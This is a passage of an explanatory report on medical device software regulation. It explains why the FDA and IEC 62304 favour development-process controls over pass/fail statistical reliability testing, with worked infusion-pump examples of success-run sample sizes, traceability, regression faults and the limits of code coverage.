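# Why medical device regulators rely on process rather than statistical reliability testing for software

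## Software validation and pass/fail reliability testing

Medical device software runs inside a medical device or performs a medical function on its own. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, and an international standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain it. Manufacturers of physical devices often show reliability by testing a sample of units and stating, at a chosen level of confidence, the lowest reliability that the results support. For software, the FDA and IEC 62304 rely mainly on controlling how the manufacturer develops the program. The usual explanation is that hardware breaks at random, while a program does the same thing every time.

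### Medical device software and its regulators

Under US law, medical devices include any instrument, machine, implant or similar article, with its parts and accessories, that is meant for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) gives examples of software that can meet this definition, including firmware that controls a device, software accessories to a device, and software that is a device on its own and runs on ordinary commercial computers. The FDA looks at each function, or distinct purpose, of a product. A product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions, some of which may not be regulated as devices because Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition.

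The FDA's *What are examples of Software as a Medical Device?* includes a program that lets a smartphone show MRI images for diagnosis and one that processes images to help detect breast cancer. A separate FDA guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), covers software that runs a production line or keeps a manufacturer's quality records. It replaced one section of the agency's older guidance on validation, and the rest of that older guidance still applies to device software.

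The FDA's device center regulates the firms that make, repackage, relabel or import medical devices sold in the US. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* describes three classes of device, with regulatory control increasing from Class I to Class III. Most Class I devices are exempt from premarket notification, or 510(k), most Class II devices require it, and most Class III devices require premarket approval.

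Manufacturers must also run a quality management system. The rules for it changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's regulation incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 by reference. The FDA regards the new requirements as substantially similar to the old ones, under which manufacturers had to validate device software. The agency's guidance documents contain only recommendations, so a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

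The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prepared IEC 62304 jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, 1.1, is IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), which combines the first edition of 2006 with one amendment. It covers the software life cycle (planning, requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance), along with risk management, version control and the handling of reported problems. The US edition, AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), bases compliance on inspecting the manufacturer's documents and assessing its processes. The standard does not cover validation and final release of the finished device, even when the device consists entirely of software.

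The FDA recognises the IEC 62304 standard and encourages manufacturers to consider it when they develop software and prepare submissions. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, thought that publication of the second edition might be delayed until 2029.

### Faults, failures and demands

A fault is a defect in a program or design, whether or not it ever causes trouble. A failure occurs when the system does not do what its requirements call for. Suppose a pump's program mishandles a change of infusion rate while an alarm is sounding. The fault has existed since a programmer wrote the code, but the failure occurs only when a nurse changes the rate during an alarm, which may not happen for years. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes such delays to branching, the ability of a program to follow different series of commands for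 different inputs. Branching can hide a defect until long after the product goes on sale.

Terminology varies between documents. The FDA writes of "defects" and "errors" where engineers might write of faults. IEC 62304 uses the broader term "anomaly", which covers any departure from expectations based on specifications or someone's experience, in the documentation as well as the code.

A systematic failure comes from a design fault and recurs whenever the same conditions do. A random hardware failure comes from a physical process such as wear, and its timing is unpredictable. For electromechanical products, the *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) from ASTM, a standards body, distinguishes early failures in badly made units, failures that occur at a constant rate through the useful life, and wear-out failures that become more frequent with age. ASTM attributes some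 of the constant-rate failures to rare factors that combine in the right mix. That description would fit many software failures too, although a program does not wear out.

A demand is one occasion when the software has to perform its function. For a pump, it could be a nurse's request for a new infusion, together with everything that affects how the program handles it, such as the rate, the alarms already sounding and the state of the battery.

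The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that the software meets in use. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a demand drawn from this profile ends in failure, so it depends on the setting as well as the program. On a general ward, most infusions might be plain fluids at ordinary rates. A neonatal unit would use much lower rates and change them more often, so the same program could fail more often there.

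### Verification and validation

Verifying software means confirming with objective evidence that the output of a development phase meets the requirements for that phase. The FDA gives the example of the design phase, in which the manufacturer confirms that the design specification correctly and completely implements the requirements specification. Testing is one way to verify software, along with code inspections, design reviews and traceability analyses, which link each requirement to the corresponding design, code and tests.

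Validating software means establishing that its specifications fit the users' needs and the intended use, and that the software can consistently meet its requirements. This involves checking the software in its real or simulated setting, inside the finished device where there is one, and depends heavily on earlier verification work.

Infusion pump software can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification requires nurses to enter the rate in millilitres per hour, but doctors on the ward prescribe in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The code may match the specification exactly, but nurses will still have to convert the units by hand.

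The FDA describes software validation as largely a matter of developing a "level of confidence" in the device. Manufacturers base this confidence on evidence such as the defects they found in specifications, their estimates of the defects that remain, and the share of the code that their tests covered. It is a judgement, but readers can easily mistake it for the confidence level in a reliability test, which is a number with an exact definition.

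### The success-run test

In a success-run test, the manufacturer runs a fixed number of trials and passes the product only if every trial succeeds. *Determining Reliability Requirements and Testing Costs in the Early Stages* (Eubanks, 2010) opens with a systems engineer asking how many units to put through such a test. The product is a single-use auto-injector for patients at home, and it needs to be 95% reliable. The project manager worries about the cost and adds that, according to marketing, none of the injectors can fail.

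ASTM defines reliability as the probability that a product will fulfil its function after a specified duration or amount of use, under specified conditions. A pass/fail test needs a clear definition of failure, such as an injector delivering less than the full dose. Every trial must have the same chance of success, and the result of one trial must not affect another. If the reliability is R, the chance that n trials all succeed is then Rⁿ.

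A product with a true reliability below R has an even smaller chance of passing. The manufacturer therefore chooses n so that Rⁿ is no larger than 1 − C, where C is the confidence it wants. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up to a whole number.

Showing with 95% confidence that a product is at least 95% reliable requires 59 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = −2.996/−0.0513 ≈ 58.4, which rounds up to 59. A product that is exactly 95% reliable has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 trials in a row. With 58 trials the chance would be 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit.

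Demonstrating a reliability of at least 99% with 95% confidence requires 299 trials without a failure, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = −2.996/−0.01005 ≈ 298.1, rounded up. This is about five times as many trials as for 95% reliability, because the permitted failure probability is a fifth as large.

The order of the two percentages matters, and people write them both ways round. Asking for 99% confidence in 95% reliability takes only 90 trials. A manufacturer can also allow a failure or two in exchange for a larger sample, as in these plans from ASTM:

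| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, one failure allowed | Trials, two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 95% | 90% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 | 130 | 165 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 | 662 | 838 |

Jose (2023) uses the usual wording, that after zero failures in 59 samples we can be 95% confident that the process is at least 95% reliable. This confidence is a property of the test procedure, which would pass a product with a true reliability below 95% less than 5% of the time.

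The 95% reliability figure is a lower limit. It does not mean that 5% of units are bad, since a perfect product would also produce 59 successes. For a device that keeps someone alive, this limit is not very reassuring, because it allows for one failure in every 20 uses. The result also does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular product is good enough. Calculating that chance would require knowing how likely the product was to be good before the test.

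The claim also applies only to the conditions tested. If the engineer fires 59 injectors at room temperature, the results are no evidence of how an injector will work after being left in a hot car for an afternoon.

Good products can also fail the test. ASTM warns that plans with no allowed failures will rarely pass a product that only just meets the requirement. By the formula, a product with a true reliability of 99% has about a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. A product would need a reliability of about 99.8% to pass nine times out of ten. Allowing one failure in 93 trials raises the 99% product's chance of passing to about 76%.

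### Fifty-nine pumps and one program

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its infusion pump delivers the right volume. Engineers take 59 pumps at random from production and set each to deliver 100 millilitres over ten hours. A pump fails if the volume it delivers is off by more than 5%, and all 59 pass.

The pumps vary slightly in motor strength and seal fit, and assembly varies from day to day. Each pump is a new draw from that variation. If one pump in 20 had a leaking seal, the engineers would expect about three leaking pumps in their sample and would find none only about 5% of the time. The manufacturer can therefore state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of pumps made this way would pass this test.

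The program does not vary in this way, because all 59 pumps carry the same one. The FDA noted in 2002 that it is not difficult to make thousands of copies of a program that "function exactly the same as the original". A conventional pump program is also deterministic, meaning that the same input and internal state always produce the same output. The engineers ran the same scripted input on every pump, so if the program handled it correctly on the first pump, it would do so on the other 58. Those 58 results add almost nothing to what the engineers know about the software.

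The software has therefore had closer to one trial than 59. With n = 1, the formula gives 5% confidence in a reliability of 95%. Even that overstates the confidence, because the formula assumes that the engineers drew their script at random from the operational profile, when they chose it themselves.

No alarm sounds during the test script, so the script misses the fault in the alarm handling. All 59 pumps pass, and the manufacturer ships the fault in every pump it sells. If the script had included a change of rate during an alarm, all 59 would have failed. A software fault of this kind makes either all of the pumps fail the test or none of them, whereas a weak seal affects only some pumps.

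In practice, sensor readings and timing differ slightly from pump to pump, so the test does sample some variation in the program's inputs. But this variation is accidental and stays close to a single scenario, so the test doesn't cover the other demands the program will encounter on a ward.

To sample those, the engineers would have to vary the demands instead of the pumps. They could run a single pump through 59 infusions drawn at random from the operational profile, including the alarms, rate changes and low batteries. This is called statistical testing, and the FDA's 2002 guidance includes it among its advanced methods. Engineers dispute, however, whether a deterministic program can have a failure probability.

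A pass/fail reliability test is often the main evidence for a pump's seals and motors, but for its software, regulators look mainly at how the manufacturer developed it. Why do they treat software differently? And do their reasons hold for AI, which may learn its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and may not always give the same output for the same input?

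## What the FDA and IEC 62304 say about the probability of software failure

In its 2002 guidance on software validation, the FDA justifies its approach by citing design errors, complexity and the limits of testing. The guidance does not use the word "deterministic", although the usual explanation for the regulators' approach is that software is deterministic. The agency discusses failure probability in other documents, which deal with estimating risk.

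The FDA (1999) said in guidance on off-the-shelf software that manufacturers should not use failure probabilities to estimate the risk from software, but it has since softened this position. In 2002 it said that testing alone cannot show that software is good enough, and it still holds this view. Neither the FDA nor the committee behind IEC 62304 claimed that statistical testing of software is worthless, though people who describe these documents often merge that claim with the other two. The FDA's 2002 guidance presents statistical testing as a source of extra assurance.

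### Testing in the 2002 guidance

Section 3.3 of the 2002 guidance lists nine ways in which software differs from hardware. The first is that software quality depends mainly on design and development, because programs are easy to copy, while hardware quality also depends on manufacture. The FDA traced the vast majority of software problems to errors made during design and development.

Software also does not wear out. The FDA thought it might even improve with age, as hidden defects are found and removed, although updates can introduce new ones. And software fails without warning, unlike some hardware. A worn pump motor may get noisier for weeks before it stops, but the fault in the pump's alarm handling gives no such sign.

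The FDA concluded that, because software is complex, manufacturers should control its development even more tightly than that of hardware. Even a short program can be hard to understand fully, and a small change in one place can cause serious problems elsewhere. This reasoning would also apply to a complex program whose outputs varied from one run to the next.

In section 4.2, the FDA advised manufacturers to prevent defects instead of trying to "test quality into" the code after writing it. Testing cannot find every hidden defect, because most programs are too complex to test exhaustively. Suppose a pump accepts rates from 0.1 to 999.9 millilitres per hour in steps of 0.1. There are almost 100 million possible changes from one rate to another. Adding ten alarms, each either on or off, raises the number of combinations to about 102 billion. Testing them all at one per second would take more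 than 3,000 years, and would still leave out the battery, the sensors and the order of events.

The FDA concluded that testing is necessary but "in most cases" not sufficient by itself to establish confidence that software is fit for its intended use. This applies equally to statistical testing and every other kind. A manufacturer that had run its pump through thousands of random infusions, for example, would still need design reviews. The FDA recommended a mixture of methods for preventing and detecting errors, and it thought the best mixture would depend on factors such as the application, the size of the project and the risk.

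The FDA's general advice on testing differs from the thinking behind a success-run test. The principles it listed included that a good test case is likely to expose an error and that a successful test finds one, whereas a success-run test succeeds only if it finds none.

To find faults, an engineer will pick awkward test cases, such as a rate change during an alarm when the battery is low. To estimate reliability, the engineer has to use cases in the proportions in which they occur on the ward, and most of those will be routine. The awkward cases will probably find more faults for the same effort, but if 3% of them fail, that does not mean that 3% of infusions will fail.

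The FDA also warned that when tests find no errors, this does not show that the software has none, and may mean only that the testing was superficial.

Most of the guidance on testing is about two ways of choosing test cases. In structural testing, engineers choose them from the code, for instance so that the program takes every branch at least once (branch coverage). In functional testing, they choose them from the specification, and include normal inputs, invalid inputs and combinations of inputs. The FDA considered branch coverage a minimum for most software products. It considered testing every path through a program generally impossible because there are too many.

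It then pointed out that with both methods, engineers have difficulty relating the point at which they stop testing to the reliability of the product. A manufacturer that has covered every branch of its pump program knows that all the code has run at least once, but not whether the pump will mishandle one infusion in a hundred or one in a million.

The FDA introduced statistical testing at this point, as a way to provide "further assurance" that software is dependable. It thought that large amounts of random test data made testers more likely to find rare conditions, or combinations of them, that neither they nor the designers had anticipated. It also noted that statistical testing covers much of the program's structure.

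Statistical testing requires stable software, so the manufacturer must finish structural and functional testing first. This order makes sense because the results apply only to the version that the engineers tested. If a fault shows up on the 200th demand and a programmer fixes it, the 199 earlier successes came from the old version. The engineers may be able to argue that the fix could not have affected those results, but the FDA warned that even a small change can have a large effect on the whole system.

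The FDA's idea of an operational profile was broader than the one used so far in this report, with expected, hazardous and malicious use as examples. If a manufacturer drew a third of its test demands from simulated attacks, the tests might be good at finding security faults, but any resulting failure probability would apply to that artificial mixture of demands and not to use on an ordinary ward.

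In its single paragraph on statistical testing, the FDA set no target failure probability, number of test cases or confidence level. It also did not advise every manufacturer to use the method, saying only that they "can" employ it, whereas it used "should" for many other activities.

Still, the FDA evidently considered software reliability meaningful, because it mentioned it in several other parts of the guidance. It gave reliability as an example of a quality factor for the development plan and of a performance requirement for the software specification. It also included reliability measurements among the matters that system-level testing should address. It wanted tests at the user's site to run long enough for the system to encounter a wide range of conditions and events, which might expose faults that normal activity would not reveal.

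### Severity in place of probability

Off-the-shelf software is a generally available component, such as an operating system, that a device manufacturer uses without full control over its life cycle. In its 1999 guidance on such software, the FDA started with the definition of risk in international standards, which combines the severity of a harm with its probability.

The FDA divided this probability into a clinical part and a software part. Manufacturers could estimate the clinical part from the patient population, the skills of the users and the labelling. They would normally estimate the software part from failure rates, but the FDA wrote that software failures are "systematic in nature" and that traditional statistical methods therefore cannot determine their probability. It concluded that manufacturers should manage software risk according to the severity of the harm a failure could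 cause.

The FDA first writes that the probability of software failure "can not be determined". In the next paragraph, it writes that risk estimates based on failure rates "cannot easily be estimated", and it ends by calling the calculation of risk from failure rates "generally not justified". Only the first statement rules out failure probabilities in principle, since the other two leave room for an exception if someone could make a good enough case.

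The FDA gave no argument for concluding that the probability of a software failure "cannot be determined" because the failure is "systematic". The conditions that cause a systematic failure may arise often or rarely. For the pump's alarm fault, a hospital could use ordinary statistics to measure how often they arise, by counting the infusions that include a rate change during an alarm. The manufacturer has difficulty doing this because it does not know about the fault, and so does not know what to count.

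In 1999 the FDA objected to putting a software failure rate into the risk calculation, but it did not abandon likelihood altogether. It defined hazard mitigation as reducing a hazard's severity, its likelihood or both, and it allowed either one as a basis for judging the remaining risk. It also asked manufacturers to submit any data on experience with the off-the-shelf software in the same or a related application, and promised that reviewers would consider them.

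Severity then determined how much evidence a manufacturer had to provide. One of the FDA's examples was a corneal topographer, a device that maps the curvature of the eye and often ran on Windows. The worst likely result of a malfunction was that someone would accept an incorrect image as correct. The FDA considered the risk to the patient small, so it required only basic documentation.

If a failure could still cause death or serious injury after the manufacturer had reduced the hazard, the FDA also expected the manufacturer to provide assurance about the software developer's methods, preferably from an audit. If the manufacturer could not arrange an audit, the software might not be suitable for the device. The manufacturer had to show that the developer had worked carefully because it could not argue that failures would be rare.

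The FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) applied the same argument to device software in general. It called software failures "systemic" instead of "systematic". The FDA did not explain the change, but it probably meant the same thing, since the rest of the sentence closely follows the 1999 text.

The 2005 guidance also recommended that manufacturers estimate risk from the severity of the hazard, "assuming that the failure will occur", which in effect sets the probability of failure to 1.

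The amount of documentation depended on a "level of concern", which could be minor, moderate or major. Manufacturers had to determine the level before taking any safety measures into account, by considering the worst clinical consequences they could reasonably foresee. Software that controls an infusion of a powerful drug would have been of major concern, because a malfunction could kill the patient. Ten years of use without a failure would not have lowered the level, since it depended on what a failure could do and not on how often one happened.

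### The FDA's change of wording in 2023

The FDA replaced the 2005 guidance in June 2023. It still recommends that manufacturers estimate the risk of each hazard, but its discussion of risk no longer includes the statement that traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure. The FDA instead writes in a footnote that this probability is often difficult to estimate adequately, and that unrealistically low estimates could lead manufacturers to choose the wrong safety measures. It adds that "in some instances" it may be wiser to identify the failures that could lead to a hazardous situation than to estimate how likely they are. In such cases, the manufacturer should set the probability of the software failure to 1.

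In 1999 and 2005, the FDA held that the nature of software failures meant traditional statistics could not determine their probability. By contrast, its concern in 2023 was that manufacturers would guess the probability and underestimate it. That is a good reason to distrust a figure that an engineer has written into a spreadsheet without evidence, but a weaker reason to distrust a bound from a well-designed test. The 2023 wording does not rule out using a probability that the manufacturer can support, although the footnote gives no example of an adequate estimate.

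The 2023 guidance also replaced the three levels of concern with two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. A manufacturer should provide enhanced documentation if, before any risk controls are applied, a failure or flaw in the software could present a hazardous situation with a "probable" risk of death or serious injury. The FDA says it uses "probable" to exclude purely hypothetical risks, so a manufacturer does not have to calculate a probability.

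The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (August 2023) gives two examples of how the agency chooses a documentation level. In the first, a phone camera tracks a patient's eye movements to help assess mild concussion. The FDA assigns it basic documentation because the injury is mild and the device does not make a diagnosis on its own. The second is a program that screens images of the retina for disease. It needs enhanced documentation because a false result could lead to serious harm. The FDA does not mention the error rate of either device.

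The previous version, FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2019), still contained the 1999 passage almost word for word, including the phrase "systematic in nature". The FDA removed the passage after 24 years, in the August 2023 version, which refers manufacturers to the June guidance for advice on risk assessment. The agency gave no specific reason for the removal. According to the RAPS trade report *FDA updates off-the-shelf software guidance to reflect least burdensome approach*, the new version brought the guidance closer to the FDA's broader approach to device software.

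The FDA still tends to avoid asking how likely a failure is. In its February 2026 guidance on software for production lines and quality records, it asks manufacturers to consider failures that are "reasonably foreseeable (as opposed to likely)". Its example is a power cut, which may not be likely but is foreseeable over the life of a production system. That guidance does not cover the software in devices, but there too the FDA prefers that manufacturers list what could go wrong and focus on the failures with the worst consequences.

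### The probability of 1 in IEC 62304

IEC 62304 divides software into three safety classes. Class A is for software that presents the least danger, and class C is for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury. The class determines how much of the standard's development work the manufacturer must do and document.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 said that if a hazard could arise from software not behaving as specified, "the probability of such a malfunction shall be assumed to be 100%", as quoted by the Johner Institute. The committee explained that there was "no agreement" on how to determine the probability of software failures with traditional statistical methods. This is a more modest claim than the FDA's, because experts may disagree about a method that works.

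A calculation shows what the rule does. The Johner Institute uses the example of a program that displays the wrong medication. Three things have to happen before it harms a patient:

- the program displays the wrong drug
- nobody notices before the patient takes it
- the patient reacts badly to it.

Suppose that staff miss one such error in ten, and that one patient in five who takes the wrong drug suffers serious harm. These figures are only for illustration. The chance of harm each time someone uses the program is the product of the three probabilities:

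| Chance that the program displays the wrong drug | Chance that nobody notices | Chance of serious harm | Overall chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02, or 1 in 50 uses |
| 0.01 (estimated) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 uses |
| 0.001 (estimated) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000 uses |

Setting the probability of a software failure to 1 does not set the probability of harm to 1, because harm also depends on the other two steps. The result in the top row is not a forecast, though. If it were, a hospital that used the program 100 times a day would expect two serious injuries daily, and nobody would sell such a product.

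Suppose the manufacturer accepts serious harm in no more than one use in 100,000. The program may then display the wrong drug at most once in 2,000 uses, since 0.00001 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0005. If the manufacturer has to assume that the program always fails, it can reduce the risk only by improving the other two steps. With the chance of a bad reaction still at 0.2, staff could miss no more than one error in 20,000, which is too much to expect of a human check.

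The Johner Institute's main objection to the 100% rule follows from this. In a physical device, the manufacturer can often add protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the flow from a pump. Standalone software has no hardware of its own to protect the patient, so the rule would make almost any serious hazard look unacceptable, however good the program was. The institute goes a little too far in concluding that external measures do not work for standalone software. A pharmacist's check is an external measure, though checks by people are usually weaker than physical limits.

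It raises other objections to this assumption. A single test with the correct output shows that the program does not fail every time, so the assumption is false if taken literally. The probability of user error is also hard to estimate, yet nobody requires manufacturers to assume that users always make mistakes. The estimate also doesn't need to be very precise, because the probability categories manufacturers use in risk assessments usually each span a factor of 100.

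Georg Heidenreich, a member of the German standards committee who followed the discussions in the international working group, replied that critics had misread the rule. He said the 100% assumption applied only to safety classification, and manufacturers were not supposed to use it when deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

The assumption that software will fail makes more sense when it is used to assign a safety class. If a manufacturer could put its software in a low class by arguing that it rarely fails, the low class would excuse the manufacturer from much of the work meant to make failures rare. Assuming that the software will fail prevents this circular argument by making the class depend on the consequences of a failure.

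The 2015 amendment settled the question in Heidenreich's favour. The standard still contains the sentence "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", but the assumption now applies only to determining the safety class. When manufacturers estimate risk, they may use a more realistic probability. The Johner Institute reports that some auditors and reviewers still apply the old sentence.

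The FDA's 2005 guidance recommended assuming failure when estimating risk. Heidenreich ruled out that use of the assumption for IEC 62304, so his reply does not defend the FDA's guidance. A manufacturer selling the same device in Europe and the United States could have faced two different rules, at least between 2015 and 2023.

Manufacturers that are allowed to use a realistic probability still need a way to estimate it. The Johner Institute suggests that if a manufacturer develops software properly and its tests run close to 100% of the relevant code, it should be able to assume no more than one failure in 100 uses. For software already proven in use, the institute suggests a figure at least ten times lower. These are the two estimates in the table above, and neither would meet the limit of one wrong drug in 2,000 uses.

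The institute does not derive these figures from data, so they are best treated as rules of thumb. The number of faults in a program is also a poor guide to how often it will fail. For Windows XP, the institute cites an estimate of 30 defects per 1,000 lines of code, or more than a million in total, and an average of 300 hours between failures. Most of those defects must have caused trouble very rarely or not at all.

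The most reliable source, according to the institute, is data from actual use, such as user feedback, error logs and records of what users enter. A manufacturer usually has no such data for a new device, though it may have some for a similar earlier product. Otherwise it has to rely on tests, which the institute regards as a way to estimate an upper limit on the probability of failure. The FDA's 2023 position is similar. A manufacturer may use a probability if it can defend it, but neither the FDA nor the standard provides a method for calculating one.

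### What is in force

As of December 2026, the documents stand as follows:

| Document | Status | Position on failure probability or testing |
|---|---|---|
| FDA off-the-shelf guidance, 1999 and 2019 versions | Replaced in August 2023 | Traditional statistics cannot determine the probability, so use severity |
| FDA validation guidance, 2002 | In force, except for section 6 | Testing alone is usually insufficient; statistical testing can add assurance |
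| FDA premarket guidance, 2005 | Replaced in June 2023 | Assume that the failure will occur |
| FDA premarket guidance, 2023 | In force | The probability is often hard to estimate; in some instances, set it to 1 |
| IEC 62304, 2006 edition | Replaced by edition 1.1 | Assume a probability of 100% |
| IEC 62304, edition 1.1 (2015) | Current | Assume a probability of 1 for safety classification only |

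The FDA's quality management regulation is binding, unlike the guidance documents. Since February 2026, its design requirements have been those in clause 7.3 of ISO 13485. The FDA notes that the regulation no longer uses the terms "design controls" and "design validation", but that clause 7.3 describes what they covered.

Clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to document their plans for verifying and validating a design, including the methods, the acceptance criteria and, as appropriate, statistical techniques with a rationale for the sample size. The clause makes no exception for software. In the standard, "as appropriate" means that the requirement applies unless the manufacturer can justify leaving it out. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that a scripted test of one function needs no statistics. But if it runs the same script on 59 pumps and presents the result as evidence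 about the software, it should expect to explain what population the 59 pumps are a sample of.

The binding rule requires manufacturers to consider whether statistical techniques are appropriate, but it does not require a reliability test for software or set a limit on the probability of failure.

IEC 62304 will not change soon. A previous attempt at a second edition reached a draft for voting. That draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021), would have extended the standard from medical devices to health software in general and introduced a "software process rigor level". The IEC withdrew the project around the end of 2021. According to the Johner Institute, an earlier draft kept the sentence about assuming a probability of 1 and the explanation that it applies only to classification.

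The working group then started again and circulated a new committee draft in 2025, which received almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026, the group planned to issue a second committee draft within weeks, so vendors who had given August 2026 as the new edition's publication date were mistaken. The Johner Institute reported that the IEC forecast publication in October 2028, but the institute considered 2029 more realistic because it did not expect the final draft before 2028. Edition 1.1, with its narrower rule, remains current until the new edition is published.

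## Assurance through the development process

Neither the FDA nor IEC 62304 sets a limit on how often software may fail, so a manufacturer has to make the case for its software by showing how it specified, designed, reviewed, tested and changed the program, and by keeping records that an inspector can check. Process assurance is the confidence that comes from this evidence.

The FDA does not recommend a particular life-cycle model, and IEC 62304 does not require one. A team may finish each step before starting the next or repeat the steps many times, as long as it carries out and documents them.

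### One requirement from hazard to test

The requirement "the pump shall refuse a rate above the drug's limit" comes from a hazard analysis, in which the team lists the ways the pump could hurt a patient. For example, a nurse who means to enter 10.0 millilitres per hour could miss the decimal point and enter 100, and ten times the intended rate of a powerful drug could kill the patient.

The team then chooses a way to control the risk. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* (Höss, Lampe and colleagues, 2014) explains that ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks safe design above protective measures, and protective measures above warnings. A note in the manual about decimal points would be the weakest option, so the team decides to have the software check every rate against a limit for the drug.

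This check becomes a software requirement. The FDA wants requirements that engineers can measure or objectively verify, including those for input limits and error handling. The pump requirement is still too vague because it doesn't specify what happens at exactly the limit or to the infusion already running. Suppose the team decides that the pump will accept a rate equal to the limit and, after refusing a rate, will continue at the old one.

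In the architecture, the team divides the program into parts and decides which part checks the rate. If the check were in the part that reads the keypad, a rate that arrived over the hospital network would bypass it. The team therefore puts the check just before the motor control, which every rate has to pass through. The detailed design then describes each part in enough detail that the programmer does not have to guess. It specifies, for example, that the limit is in millilitres per hour and that the pump refuses every rate for a drug with no limit on file.

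The code itself is short:

```
if requested_rate > drug_limit:
    show "Rate above limit for this drug"
else:
    pump_rate = requested_rate
```

Before anyone runs new code, a colleague reads it against the design and the company's coding rules. The FDA considers such inspections very effective at finding errors early. It also recommends independent reviewers where possible, since people find it extremely difficult to validate their own work.

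Unit tests come next. A unit is the smallest part of the program that the team handles separately, and IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer decide how small that is. Programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a range, so testers choose values on either side of it. For a drug with a limit of 20.0 millilitres per hour, the boundary-value tests could be:

| Requested rate (ml/h) | Correct response | Response if the programmer wrote "greater than or equal to" |
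|---|---|---|
| 19.9 | Accept | Accept |
| 20.0 | Accept | Refuse |
| 20.1 | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the middle test exposes the mistake. A tester who picked rates at random from the 9,999 the pump accepts would choose 20.0 about once in 10,000 tries.

Integration tests check that the parts work together, for instance that the drug library supplies its limits in the unit that the rate check uses. In the system test, an engineer enters 20.1 on a finished pump, looks for the message and measures the flow to confirm that it has not changed. The FDA also considers it essential to test at the user's site, with the hardware and software that the site will use.

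### The record that links the steps

A traceability record for the rate limit might look like this, with invented reference numbers:

| Item | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-07 | Nurse enters too high a rate and the patient receives an overdose |
| Requirement | SR-31 | Refuse a rate above the drug's limit and keep the old rate |
| Design | D-12 | Rate check just before the motor control |
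| Code | rate_check, version 1.4 | The four lines above |
| Unit tests | UT-112 to UT-114 | 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 ml/h |
| System test | ST-40 | Enter 20.1 on a finished pump and measure the flow |

The FDA recommends tracing in both directions, from requirements forward to tests and from code back to requirements. An engineer may find a requirement that nobody has tested, or code that matches no requirement. Such code could be a leftover or a function that nobody has assessed for risk.

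Höss and colleagues built this into their ordinary tools at the Heidelberg Ion-Beam Therapy Center, a hospital facility that treats cancer with beams of protons and carbon ions. Each change request or safety measure had a numbered ticket, and programmers could quote the number when they saved the corresponding code. Each ticket for a safety measure passed through four people, any of whom could reject it.

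### Changes after release

Configuration control means recording which versions of the code, documents and tests belong to each release. Without it, a manufacturer could have perfect test results for a program slightly different from the one it sells.

The manufacturer investigates each reported problem and decides whether to change the software. It makes any change under the same controls and verifies the result. The FDA also wants manufacturers to look for the root cause and treat each anomaly as a symptom of a weakness in the quality system. If the programmer confused two units of measurement, for example, the manufacturer might correct the code and then add units to its review checklist.

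A change can also break parts of the program that nobody touched. Engineers therefore work out what the change could affect, then do regression testing, which means rerunning tests that the program passed before.

Suppose the first version of the pump halves the limit when the drug is double strength. A hospital then asks for a lower limit for newborns, and a programmer adds lines 2 and 3:

```
1  limit = adult_limit
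2  if patient is newborn:
3      limit = newborn_limit
4  if drug is double strength:
5      limit = adult_limit / 2
```

Line 5 was correct before the change. Now it replaces the newborn limit with half the adult one. With limits of 20.0 for adults and 2.0 for newborns, the program gives these results:

| Patient | Drug strength | Correct limit (ml/h) | Limit in the program (ml/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
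| Adult | Standard | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Adult | Double | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Newborn | Standard | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Newborn | Double | 1.0 | 10.0 |

The program still passes the old tests, which cover only adults, and a new test for a newborn on the standard drug. But a newborn on the double-strength drug could receive ten times the permitted rate. To find this fault, someone has to notice that the change affects line 5 and write a test for the combination.

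### What code coverage measures

Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Full statement coverage means every line has run at least once. The three passing tests achieve this, because the newborn test runs line 3 and the test of the adult on the double-strength drug runs line 5.

The three tests also take every branch, so the team could report full statement and branch coverage and still release the fault.

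A single test of a newborn on the double-strength drug would also run all five lines. It would exercise only two of the four branches, since both conditions would be true, but it would expose the fault. Higher coverage therefore does not always mean a better set of tests.

Path coverage requires a test of every route through the code. Here there are four, one for each row of the table, so a team that tested all of them against the correct limits would find the fault. But each independent condition doubles the number of routes, so a program with 30 in a row has more than a billion. The FDA advises manufacturers to match coverage to the risk, and considers branch coverage alone insufficient for high-integrity software.

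Even full path coverage does not prove that a program is correct. In the rate check, testing rates of 15.0 and 25.0 covers both paths but would not reveal that the programmer had mishandled 20.0. Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If patients with kidney failure need a lower limit and nobody wrote that requirement, the tests can cover every path in the program without exposing the omission.

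### Safety classes and workload

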